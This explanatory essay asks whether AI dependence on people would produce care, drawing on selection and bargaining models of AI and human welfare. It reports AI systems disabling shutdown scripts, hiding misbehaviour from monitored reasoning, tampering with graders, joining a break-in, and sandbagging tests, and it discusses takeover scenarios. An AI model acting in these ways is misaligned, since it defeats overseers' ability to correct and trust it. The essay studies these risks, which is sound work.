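Current language models don't meet even the first condition. A model's input is text, sometimes with images or sound, and a falling voltage in the data centre doesn't change that input. A developer could feed in a battery reading, but the model could process it without feeling a need, just as a driver can read a fuel gauge without feeling thirsty. If a model writes that it needs people, it may be because it learned from people who wrote such things.

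A robot that felt its own needs might still feel nothing for its mechanic. Man and Damasio suggest a separate requirement, that the robot should also feel empathy, so that it would register harm to others as harm to itself. They evidently didn't expect vulnerability alone to produce concern for others.

### Does any goal create an interest in continuing?

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a machine can have an interest in its own survival without having a body or feelings. A robot whose only goal is to play good chess can't play once someone has switched it off. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving. The same is true of almost any goal, and most goals are also easier to achieve with more resources. Omohundro expected these tendencies in any sufficiently advanced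 system unless its designers deliberately counteracted them.

If he is right, a model could have a stake in the people who run it without the machinery that Man and Damasio describe. But his argument applies only to a system that understands its own situation and has goals that extend into the future. A system whose only goal is to finish its current calculation has no reason to care what happens afterwards.

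It is unclear how well this describes present models. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown program. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test and found that the models stopped doing this when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. The models may have been trying to follow conflicting instructions. But Omohundro predicted that a system would keep itself running in order to finish its work, and it can do so without fearing being switched off.

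The interest he describes is also a poor basis for care. The chess robot values an electrician only for the current he supplies, so it has as much reason to replace him with a more reliable electrician as to look after him. If a copy could play equally well elsewhere, the robot might not even need that electrician to keep its own machine on.

### Whose help counts?

If a model did acquire a stake in those who supply it, they would be a small group. Mint names eight companies with which Anthropic has large contracts, including Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom. Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and its seven founders together control just over half the votes on most shareholder matters. The group would not include a retired fisherman in Laguna, for example, because he supplies none of what Claude needs.

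A system that depends on TSMC's engineers also depends indirectly on many people outside the list of contracts, because the engineers need farmers, nurses and teachers. But this dependence protects those people only as contributors, so people who contribute nothing would again be left out.

If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, Mohseni treats the people who control it as the other party. The need would then belong to those people, as would any concern that grows out of it. The rest of us would face the more familiar worry of whether a few companies need us.

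### How far people depend on AI

Businesses have quickly come to rely on these systems. Zapier, which sells automation software, polled 500 American executives in 2026 and concluded that 47 per cent of firms would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier cut off service the next day, according to ITPro. Zapier has a commercial interest in the subject, and executives may misjudge how well their staff would cope. Since April 2026, the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, has exceeded the company's staff costs, excluding pay in shares (Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*).

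Ordinary users gain too. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it. But most of them could probably still manage without it, as they did in 2022, so this benefit doesn't show that they need it.

Relying on AI may also mean relying less on other people. One Anthropic employee wrote that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help getting a program to run, and that each favour created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". The employee wrote that Claude is faster and leaves no debt.

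## Would AI systems that depend on people come to care for them?

AI systems' dependence on people would benefit people only if it changed how the systems behave. Selection could change their behaviour if people keep and copy the models that help them, and training could make a single system more likely to help. Either process could produce systems that help people without caring about them.

### Helping as insurance

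Lo and Zhao treat AI models as a population in which some families become more common than others. The copies in a family, or lineage, share the same trained weights and often the same data centres. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts a few months to a year, a copy earns resources such as revenue, which fund more copies in the next cycle. It can put all its resources into copying or use a share c for a service to people, such as public-health work. Helping therefore slows a lineage's growth in ordinary times.

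Because the copies share so much, a flaw in their common software or a shortage of electricity might stop all of them at once. Lo and Zhao write p for the chance of such a shock in any cycle. After a shock, the copies need someone to restore them. If people prefer to restore those that have helped them, a lineage that gives up some growth in ordinary cycles to help people gets protection in return, much like a household that pays for fire insurance.

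Suppose that each cycle has a 2 per cent chance of a shock (p = 0.02), that helping reduces a copy's growth by 10 per cent (c = 0.10), that people restore only the copies that have helped them, and that the AI can't restore itself. A lineage in which no copy helps dies out at the first shock. One in which every copy helps survives shocks but grows 10 per cent less than a selfish rival in every ordinary cycle. If only a fifth of the copies help, the lineage grows just 2 per cent less in ordinary cycles, and people restore the helpers after a shock. Because growth compounds, Lo and Zhao look for the share of helpers that gives the highest average logarithm of growth. Here that share is exactly a fifth, and a lineage with this mixture outgrows an all-helping one by about 5 per cent per cycle on average.

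In practice people make mistakes, and AI may be able to repair some of the damage. Let q be the accuracy with which people favour helpers, so that they restore a helper with probability q and a non-helper with probability 1 − q. Let t be the difference between these two, 2q − 1, and let h be the AI's own capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to restore it. If people restore copies but give no other reward, selection favours a share of helping equal to

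p/c − (1 − p)(1 − q)/t − (1 − p)h/t

or to 0 when this is negative, and to 1 when it is more than 1. The first part is the value of helping as insurance. The second subtracts the protection that selfish copies get free when people restore them by mistake, and the third subtracts the protection that the lineage can provide for itself.

With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, the favoured share is at most 0.20. It drops to about 0.15 if people are 95 per cent accurate, and to about 0.04 if the AI also has a tenth of people's capacity to restore it. The share is zero once h reaches about 0.20, even if people never make a mistake, so helping can disappear while people still do most of the repairs. It is also zero if q is below about 0.86, even if the AI can't restore itself at all.

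So even total dependence doesn't favour helping unless people favour the machines that help them. If helping makes people healthier and more numerous, they can restore more machines of every lineage, including those that didn't help. The lineage that helped has then used its own resources to protect its rivals as well as itself. Bacteria that share a soybean plant face the same problem, and in Lo and Zhao's model people have to impose sanctions on unhelpful machines, as the plant does on unhelpful bacteria. The machines in Butler's letter all needed humanity, but kind ones had no advantage over unkind ones.

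The prospects improve if people also reward helpers in ordinary cycles. Selection favours every copy helping when t times the reward, measured as a fraction of a copy's usual growth, is at least c. With q = 0.95, a reward of about 11 per cent is enough. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with t in place of relatedness. Customers already reward useful models by paying for them, so the case without rewards may understate the present prospects. But customers pay for what they like, so a model could earn the reward by flattering them without doing them any good.

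The calculation also assumes that some copies can help while others don't, but copies of one model may behave very similarly. If all the copies acted alike in each cycle, a lineage would do best by always helping or never helping. Under Lo and Zhao's formula for that case, with the same p and c and no self-repair, helping is better only if q is above about 0.994, because a selfish lineage can survive on just a few mistaken restorations. These quantities are hard to estimate for real systems, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

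Dependence may also shrink as AI develops. A lineage could put resources into repairing itself instead of helping people, and selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same resources, so helping would stop abruptly once self-repair gave more. Population growth can have a similar effect without any new technology. If people can restore only so many copies, each copy in a growing population can expect less from them, and h rises.

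People can still be protected by machines' need for them, even when the machines help them too little. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the AI couldn't restore itself, and selection favoured a helping share of 20 per cent when people needed 32 per cent to keep up their numbers as AI spread. As people declined, they could restore fewer machines, so each shock cut the AI population more deeply. People then recovered, although the machines had not become more helpful.

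### Who will do the checking?

Checking which AI systems help takes effort, but everyone benefits when AI helps more, so each person would do better to leave the checking to others. Lo and Zhao model this with some people who check carefully and others who restore machines at random. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, those who check do worse than those who don't and eventually disappear. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and no self-repair, selection would favour any helping only if more than about 71 per cent of people checked and never made a mistake.

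Checking can sustain itself if enough people already check and they keep enough of the benefit. Lo and Zhao treat checking as a trait that people inherit. This is the least convincing part of the model, because people can also organize checking, as towns do when they collect taxes and hire food inspectors. A public agency could test AI systems in the same way, although voters would have to agree to pay for it, and its tests would have to be accurate.

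While people control which systems run, they can also punish the unhelpful ones. In an example from Lo and Zhao, helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to help by 15 per cent and escaping human control by 20 per cent. The people who judge the systems are wrong a tenth of the time. Systems that really help grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of the growth of systems judged unhelpful. Selfish systems outgrow them if the penalty is lighter, and pretenders do if it is heavier, because judges sometimes punish honest helpers by mistake but never catch pretenders.

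Something similar has already happened in training. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study in which Bowen Baker and his colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

Even real help may not last long after the penalties end. Suppose people then restore all machines whether or not they help, and helping reduces a lineage's growth factor by 5 per cent each cycle. After 50 cycles, the ratio of a fully helpful lineage's size to a selfish one's would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value.

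Lo and Zhao's model includes what a system does for people but not why it does it, so a copy that helped out of something like kindness would do exactly as well as one that helped by rote. Selection might produce something like affection in machines, as Trivers thought it did in people, but the model gives no reason to expect this.

### Breeding useful machines

Selection of this kind can be slow. In simulations of what happens after human control ends, Lo and Zhao's AI populations typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to get close to the favoured share. Developers don't have to wait that long, because they can choose which behaviour to train and which models to release.

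Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the most influential AI systems could become selfish anyway. Systems differ, people copy some more than others, and copies inherit the features of the originals, which is all that natural selection requires. He expected that competition would weaken developers' safety measures and that systems altruistic towards people would lose out to selfish ones.

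The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets these minimum conditions, but they think evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Most changes in living things are small and unplanned, whereas engineers can foresee some of a change's effects, redesign a whole system at once and borrow improvements from competitors. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility and obedience. Even ruthless competition needn't produce ruthless animals if the breeder picks the gentlest. Foresight Institute's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a summary of a talk by Boudry, makes the same comparison with dogs.

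*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes this idea further, arguing that nothing in the way people select and train AI would give it a desire to dominate, because people select it for being useful. According to the paper, they are more likely to get a system that slavishly pleases its users, with the danger that it will reinforce some users' unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions.

The comparison with domestication is apt, but it should lower our hopes of care as well as our fear of aggression. Belyaev's tame foxes wanted people's attention, and developers who reward answers that people approve of may likewise get systems that seek approval. Caring about someone sometimes means telling them things they don't want to hear, and selection for pleasing people works against that honesty.

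It is also doubtful that selecting for usefulness reliably produces docility. Lo and Zhao describe an OpenAI test in 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pursuit of high scores could explain this without any desire for power, but breaking into another company is not docile behaviour, whatever the motive.

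Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave aside Omohundro's argument about self-preservation. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry replies that the argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related. He and Friederich partly share Hendrycks's fear. They accept that selection could make highly intelligent systems a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

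### Agents that share each other's hunger

Researchers can test more directly whether vulnerable agents learn to help each other. Kingson Man, who with Damasio had proposed building vulnerable machines, later simulated such agents with Yoshida. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) adapts an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh with a neighbour who had none. Two simulated agents each have high or low energy. At every step, high energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low, and only food restores it. One agent controls all the food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

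Yoshida and Man used reinforcement learning to train the agent with the food, and compared four versions, running each 20 times. In the first, the agent earned reward only for keeping its own energy up. In the second, it could also see its partner's energy. In the third, half of the partner's shortfall counted as its own, but it couldn't see the partner's state. In the fourth, it could see its partner's energy and also shared half of the shortfall.

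Agents in the first two versions rarely passed food, and their runs soon ended. When an agent shared its partner's shortfall, both lasted far longer. It gave food constantly if it couldn't see the partner's state and more selectively if it could. Knowing that a partner was in need made no difference unless the agent also had a stake in that partner.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, made the task harder by requiring the agent to carry food to its partner and work out the partner's energy from outward signs. When the agent only received information about its partner's energy, both agents survived for about 350 steps on average. They survived for about 2,150 steps when the agent instead shared its partner's energy shortfall, and for up to about 2,800 when it had both.

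Another version in both papers comes closer to mutual dependence. Both agents can move and find food, but one that runs too low on energy can't move again until the other feeds it. Accidents can also disable an agent, with a chance of 1 in 2,000 at each step. Each may therefore need the other to survive, yet agents rewarded only for their own energy never learned to help. Both agents ran on the same trained network, so they were about as alike as two agents can be, but neither likeness nor mutual dependence was enough to produce even cooperation in this experiment.

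The agents were short-sighted, though. Training discounted rewards by 1 per cent for each step of delay, so a reward 500 steps away was worth less than 1 per cent of an immediate one. An agent that might not have an accident for another thousand steps therefore had little to gain by keeping its rescuer alive. The theory of reciprocity likewise holds that helping benefits the helper only if it values future rewards enough. More far-sighted agents might have learned to rescue each other.

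Agents helped when they shared a partner's shortfall, but Yoshida and Man built that sharing in. Like Roberts's k, it made part of the partner's loss the helper's own. In the first simulation, the partner could do nothing for the agent with the food, so that agent's generosity did not come from depending on the partner.

It is harder to tell whether such an agent cares, because its only way to escape its partner's hunger was to feed the partner. To test this, researchers could let the agent switch off the link between its own state and its partner's. An agent trained only to reduce its total shortfall would presumably do so, whereas someone who cared, like the mother in Allport's example, would not.

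Likeness did matter for reading a partner's needs. The agent first learned how its own energy produced outward signs, then used this to interpret its partner's signs. This worked because both expressed their energy in the same way, which recalls Hume's account of sympathy. A machine built very differently from us couldn't read people this way, although it might learn from examples what human expressions mean. The researchers were surprised that agents that shared the shortfall but hadn't learned to read the signs still kept their partners alive for longer, about 1,600 steps on average in one version. Perhaps even a crude link to another's state is enough to prompt some help.

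Designers can also vary an agent's stake in others. In 2020 Baker trained agents at OpenAI, randomly mixing each agent's rewards with those of other agents and leaving each uncertain about the mixture. The agents learned to return cooperation, take account of reputations and form teams, whereas agents trained only for their own reward typically fail in such situations. Baker supplied the stakes that led to these strategies but didn't program the strategies themselves. Reciprocity alone doesn't show that an agent cares about its partners, because it may help them only when they help it.

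*Can AIs Care About Us, and Should We Care About Them?* suggests designing AI around interdependence and a kind of "proto-gratitude". It also argues that AI is best understood as an extension of human abilities rather than a partner. If that is right, AI would be a tool like a pair of glasses, and we would have no reason to expect it to care for us.

### Language models as partners

Unlike Yoshida and Man's agents, which began with no knowledge of how anyone treats a partner, language models have learned from what people write about friendship, debts and betrayal. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had several models play ten-round games. In their prisoner's dilemma, players got 8 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got none.

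One simple opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. OpenAI's GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what this opponent would do, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned the highest score because the opponent's moves were fixed. GPT-4 became more forgiving, as people do in similar experiments, when the researchers pointed out that the other player could make mistakes.

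Self-interest doesn't explain everything GPT-4 did. In another game, two players choose between two events. They score only if they choose the same one, and each prefers a different one. Against an opponent that alternated between the events, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time. It scored 10 in half the rounds and nothing in the rest, averaging 5, when alternating too would have averaged 8.5. It could predict the opponent's moves from the fifth round, but didn't act on its predictions. It coordinated better, including with human players, when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

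All of these models are old now. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports a repeated prisoner's dilemma played by somewhat newer ones, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Their penalties tended to fall from round to round, which suggests that they cooperated more as the game went on. These models are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

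Neither study shows much about care. The models that cooperated may have been reciprocating, or repeating what people write about this famous game. They didn't need the other player, and as far as anyone knows the points made no difference to them. A better test would pair a model with someone who could never help it in return, and helping that person would interfere with a task the model was trying to finish.

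There is also some evidence that models respond to likeness. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by an AI, and asked which item to choose. When GPT-4 had written the AI version, models chose it 89 per cent of the time for products, compared with 36 per cent for human raters. The gap was smaller for papers (78 against 61 per cent) and films (70 against 58). When the older GPT-3.5 had written the film descriptions, there was almost no gap.

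Only 13 people rated the texts, so the human figures are rough. Some models also tended to pick whichever description came first, so Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders to reduce this bias. The models may have liked the style of the writing without recognising that an AI had produced it, and choosing a product doesn't show concern for its seller. Still, the models relied on people for their training and electricity, and they did not favour descriptions written by people over AI-written ones.

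Laurito and colleagues worry that people who can't or won't pay for AI help with their writing will lose out when AI makes decisions. The same bias could weaken the insurance in Lo and Zhao's model. If people let AI judge which systems have served them well, it might favour the systems that describe their work in the most familiar style, which would lower q.

### Can there be care without kinship?

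Some developers hope to make a model caring by choosing a warm character from the many it has learned to imitate and reinforcing it in further training. Anthropic writes in its published guidelines for Claude that it hopes the model will have warmth and care for people. *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?*, a post on an internet forum, argues that the result only resembles human care. The post traces human empathy to two sources. Our ancestors lived mostly among relatives, so harm to a neighbour was also harm to shared genes. Our brains are also built alike, so seeing a devastated friend puts us in a somewhat similar state. AI systems have neither source, and their training rewards them for writing what a caring person would write.

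In the discussion below the post, its author imagines an actor who spends a week with a grieving man and learns to copy him perfectly. A doctor then offers to cure the man's parent for $100,000, which is all the man has, and he pays at once. The doctor makes the actor the same offer, but the actor refuses because he never cared about the patient. The author expects a similar difference to appear between people and AI once AI has far more power and many more options than it had in training.

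One reader objected that people cooperate to a remarkable degree with those who are not close relatives. A typical band of hunter-gatherers had 50 to 100 members, and the reader put the relatedness of two random members at only 1 or 2 per cent. Under Hamilton's rule, shared genes would then justify helping only if the recipient gained at least 50 to 100 times what the helper gave up. The author answered that cooperation probably began among kin and widened later.

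People care about many others who are not their kin, but this does little to show that AI would. Tomasello and colleagues trace human cooperation to a long history of needing partners. AI systems lack that history as well as kinship. If needing partners made our ancestors care, it did so through natural selection over many generations, which is hardly comparable to a few years of relying on engineers and power stations.

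Another objection in the discussion is harder to answer. It holds that an actor has a life and aims of his own behind the part he plays, while a language model fresh from its first training has no self behind the character and simply produces whatever character fits the text. A network that learns a complex behaviour from another's output usually picks up as much as the examples imply and its capacity allows. Personality traits also tend to carry over into new situations. A model that learned from the writing of people who care may therefore have learned something that works like care. The post's author replied that it would be natural for such a model to represent emotions internally, but that this doesn't make them the same as ours.

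The origin of human empathy doesn't determine whether AI systems could come to care for people. Batson found that people feel concern even for an unfamiliar injured dog, so a disposition can evidently extend well beyond the circumstances that produced it. Models might therefore learn to care for people from human writing, rather than because they need chips, electricity or repair.

One reader suggested testing this by giving models real freedom in an elaborate simulated world and seeing whether their kindness breaks down. Others replied that such tests are already possible, but that models often suspect they are being tested because people so rarely give them a real chance to misuse power.

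## Would the care last once AI could do without people?

An AI that needs people has a reason to keep them fit and working whether or not it cares about them, just as a farmer has a reason to service her quad bike. It loses that reason once it can replace everything they do for it. In a November 2026 preprint, Mohseni uses bargaining theory to work out when people would still be better off than they were before AI, and how much this would depend on the AI caring about them.

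### What a bargain guarantees

In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Before AI, people have the whole stock, and their welfare is 0.632 on a scale where 1 is the most that any amount of resources could bring. AI makes the resources people hold more productive, so people can be as well off as before with less. If it makes those resources five times as productive, people need only a fifth of the stock.

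In bargaining theory, neither side accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than having no deal. But even with a deal, a side may be worse off than it was before the other arrived. Suppose a company's trawlers empty a bay where a village has always fished. A villager who takes a job on a trawler does better than one who refuses, but he may still be poorer than when he fished for himself. An AI that could outbid people for land and energy would put them in a similar position. They might agree to its terms peacefully and still be worse off than if nobody had built it.

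An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only to keep them useful. Suppose it would keep 70 per cent of its productive power without them. Their help is then worth 30 per cent of its full output, so it will give up at most 30 per cent of the resources to get it. If people need 20 per cent to be as well off as before, both sides can gain from a deal. But if the AI becomes independent enough to keep 85 per cent of its productive power without them, their help is worth only 15 per cent, and it won't accept any deal that gives them the 20 per cent they need.

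People also need some minimum share to go on working and to maintain their institutions. Mohseni shows that trade with an uncaring AI can leave both sides better off only while the AI's independence is below a certain limit. That limit is 1 minus the larger of two shares, the share that keeps people productive and the share that restores their earlier welfare. If these are 5 and 20 per cent, the limit is 0.8.

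The AI's capability doesn't change this limit. An AI that is twice as capable gains twice as much from human help, but it could also produce twice as much alone. Capability matters indirectly if more capable AI needs people less. Mohseni assumes this but doesn't derive it. New kinds of work for people may keep appearing, in which case AI might never become fully independent of them.

People may do badly long before AI can do entirely without them. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them only enough to keep them working or enough to make them accept, whichever was more. If people would keep only half their old welfare when talks failed, they might get little more than that half even from an AI that could produce nothing without them. In one of Mohseni's examples, AI gains independence and bargaining power together, and trade stops keeping people above their old standard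 when AI is only about a third of the way to full independence. Trade could have kept them above it up to two-thirds of the way if they had bargained from a stronger position.

People also have leverage if they can damage the AI. That leverage is enough only if the value of their help plus the damage they could do, both as fractions of the AI's full output, exceeds the share of resources they need. A fully independent AI would gain nothing from their help, so people who needed 20 per cent of the resources would have to be able to threaten more than 20 per cent of its output. The same amount of damage matters less as the AI's output grows, because it is a smaller fraction of the total. An AI that tolerated people only because it feared them would also have a strong reason to disarm them.

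### Would AI still have work for people?

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (2024), argues that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI did every job better. The argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that a worker should do the job that means giving up the least valuable alternative. Suppose some computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 an hour as an engineer, using it to see patients would lose $1,000 of value an hour. It makes more sense to let the AI do the engineering and the human see the patients.

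This argument works only if something limits the supply of AI without also limiting the supply of people. Computing power might be such a limit, because people don't need it to live, but energy isn't, because people and computers both use it. Smith accepts that if more energy could always be turned into more computing, starving people could be profitable. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but the land and human attention they needed had become more valuable for other uses.

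Smith doubts that energy will be the only limit, since chip factories have become much more expensive while energy prices have changed little. But he stresses that good jobs are possible, not certain. When he republished the essay in 2026, he argued for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need. People's livelihoods would then depend on governments as well as on comparative advantage.

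Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something to what AI produces. If they add 3 per cent, an uncaring AI will pay at most 3 per cent of the resources for their help, which isn't enough if they need 20 per cent. Competition among AIs to hire people could raise people's pay to the full value of their help, but no higher. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* likewise points out that we can't infer from the principle what people would earn or how many would have jobs.

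### Could law protect people instead?

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson suggested that people should worry more about whether future robots obey the law than about whether they share human values. He compared this to picking a country to retire in (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*). Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the inhabitants to respect their property. If robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

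This idea is appealing because robots might uphold people's property rights to protect their own. But people have often followed the law among themselves while denying its protection to outsiders, as Hume observed of Europeans in America. Mohseni asks who would enforce the law once people had no power. If AI enforced it, people would have to rely on that AI's care for them. A built-in constraint that made each AI obey the law would itself be a form of alignment.

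This leaves out AI that enforces the law for people because making an exception would unsettle everyone else's property. In Mohseni's model, though, that disruption would count as damage the AI suffers from excluding people. A fully independent AI would have reason to keep including them only if the disruption would reduce its output by a larger fraction than the share of resources people needed. Hanson's retirees are therefore safest if they own a very small share of a very rich world's resources.

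*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that present law makes conflict between people and AI systems more likely. AI systems are the property of companies, which have good reason to shut down or reprogram a system whose goals differ from theirs. A system that understood this would have reason to resist. Each side might then do best to strike first, although both would be better off at peace. A promise not to attack wouldn't help, because if one side destroyed the other, nobody would be left to enforce it.

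They would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. People could trade computing time to an AI for a cancer treatment, for example. Each contract would be small enough for a court to enforce, and the prospect of many more would give both sides something to lose by fighting. War also destroys resources. If it would destroy 20 per cent of them and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect only 40 per cent of the original total from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that.

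As evidence that trade discourages violence, Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, each side still had something to offer the other and could still harm it.

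Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not protect people once they had nothing to offer. An AI short of chips might hire people to look after its servers, because people don't use chips. An AI short of energy would do the work itself if it needed less energy than people did. An AI could also spend its earnings on making itself more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI any right to improve or copy itself freely, and would let it keep its other rights only if it didn't use its wealth to become more dangerous to people.

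### How much would an AI have to care?

If AI no longer needs people and they can't threaten it, only care can leave them better off than before. Mohseni defines alignment more narrowly than usual, as the weight an AI gives to people's welfare compared with its own goal. An AI with a weight of 0 ignores their welfare, and one with a weight of 1 pursues nothing else. The weight describes the AI's reliable behavior, not its feelings.

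Let x be the share that restores people's earlier welfare and κ the amount of its goal that an AI can achieve with all the resources. To let people have x, the AI gives up κx of its own goal and brings them 0.632 of welfare. For a fully independent AI to prefer this to leaving people with nothing, its alignment must be greater than

κx/(κx + 0.632)

With x = 0.2, this is about 0.24 when κ is 1, 0.76 when κ is 10, and 0.97 when κ is 100. A more capable AI gives up more of its own goal for the same human benefit, so it has to care more. These values are only lower bounds, because an AI that barely preferred helping people over leaving them with nothing might still prefer to give them less than x.

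The numbers depend on the choice of units, because there is no natural way to say how many new prime numbers are worth as much to an AI as one unit of human welfare is to people. So 0.97 doesn't mean that an AI must be 97 per cent good. The upward trend holds for any fixed choice of units, but only if the AI's goal is insatiable, meaning that more resources can always serve it further, and if extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI compared with what people would gain from them.

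An AI whose goal was to find as many prime numbers as possible might be insatiable, while one whose goal was to find the first million would soon have enough. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. About 42 per cent of them required an alignment of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none did when it didn't grow. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and aren't probabilities, but they show how much his most worrying result depends on insatiable goals.

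One objection is that economic growth could greatly reduce the share of resources needed to support people. Suppose κ rises from 1 to 100 and the resources people hold also become a hundred times more productive. People then need only 0.2 per cent of the stock instead of 20 per cent, and the bound stays at 0.24. Mohseni accepts this but points out that people will always need some land, food and energy. An AI that didn't care at all would have no reason to give up even that small amount, so needing less helps people only if the AI already cares a little.

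Matthew Barnett argued in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. This is often true of people and animals. A farmer who sells her sheep no longer has a reason to shoot wolves. Mohseni agrees that people can lose an AI's help and be no worse off than they were before AI, if it can get everything it wants without taking anything from them. But an AI that wants ever more land and energy could leave people poorer by outbidding them.

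People might also want to keep the power to correct an AI, which Barnett's argument doesn't guarantee. Suppose control accounts for a fifth of people's welfare, and full control would give them a 50 per cent chance of changing what the AI does. An AI that expected to achieve its goal completely if left alone would need an alignment of at least 0.71 to accept that control. If better oversight raised the chance to 90 per cent, it would need at least 0.82. The result doesn't depend on the AI's goal being insatiable, so even an AI that wanted very little might have to care a good deal about people before it would let them correct it.

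All these calculations assume that the AI cares about people. They show how much of that care would have to remain once the AI no longer needed people, but not how the need could have produced the care or whether the care would fade.

### Would caring AI be outcompeted?

Care could fade across a population of AI systems even if no single system stopped caring. Suppose caring systems leave people 20 per cent of the resources, uncaring ones keep everything, and systems with more resources multiply faster. Mohseni shows that the uncaring systems spread unless sanctions take away at least 20 per cent of their resources on average. If each caught system loses half its resources, monitors must catch at least 40 per cent of the uncaring ones. Lo and Zhao similarly found that AI keeps helping only if people favour the systems that help.

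Monitoring is more fragile when AI does it, as it already does at Anthropic. Suppose a monitor that cares about people catches 90 per cent of the uncaring systems it checks, and an uncaring monitor catches none. With the same penalty, uncaring systems die out if they start below about 56 per cent of the population. Above that level, there are too few caring monitors to stop them, and they take over.

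AI systems that all care about people to some degree can still rely on one another to provide for them. Each system benefits when people do well, no matter which system provides for them, so those that care less tend to give less and grow faster. In Mohseni's model, one system that cares too little can eventually reduce the human share to the level that only restores people's earlier welfare, or below it. A single caring AI therefore wouldn't be enough to protect people for long.

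This assumes that systems that keep more for themselves spread faster. Developers can prevent that as long as they choose which systems to copy, as breeders choose which animals to breed. If AI could build its own chips and run its own data centres, it might make that choice itself.

### Promises made in time

While AI still needs them, people might do better to secure a promise of a fair share later. Mohseni imagines an early period in which people can still stop AI from becoming more capable and independent. If they expect to be worse off later, they will stop it, even when both sides could have gained from letting AI develop further. The promise would solve this problem, but only if something could make a much stronger AI keep it.

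A moderate amount of care may not solve the problem either. In one of Mohseni's examples, people stop development, even though both sides lose by it, in 65 per cent of possible later situations when the AI doesn't care at all, and in 86 per cent when its alignment is 0.8. They stop more often with the more caring AI because it has already given them such a good deal that they have more to lose by going on. These wasteful halts disappear only when its alignment passes about 0.995.

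People may also find it hard to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they found highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests. Even an AI that cares about people has this reason if it expects to help them by continuing. Researchers have already gotten language models to deliberately underperform. Mohseni therefore advises against halting an AI based on capability alone, and recommends building ways to enforce promises while people still have leverage.

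The best time to ask AI for a binding promise is therefore before it becomes independent. An AI that valued people for their own sake might agree willingly, since it would want its care to last.

### Institutions that stop needing people

AI's need for people as a whole doesn't protect each person. If AI can get the same help from several groups, they will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. A group gains lasting leverage only if it controls something AI can't get elsewhere, such as the most advanced chips.

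In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of people control what AI needs. Even if the AI doesn't care about them, they stay better off than before AI until its independence passes 0.92. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 when it is only half independent. This gap depends on his assumption that the others have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If the two groups were equal in both respects, the others would need no care from the AI at half independence either. Otherwise, much depends on whether the 5 per cent care about everyone else.

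Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states, economies and cultures have served people partly because they relied on human work and thought. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI gradually takes over human work, governments and companies may serve people less well, even if no machine rebels. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare this to states funded by oil, which have less reason to invest in their citizens.

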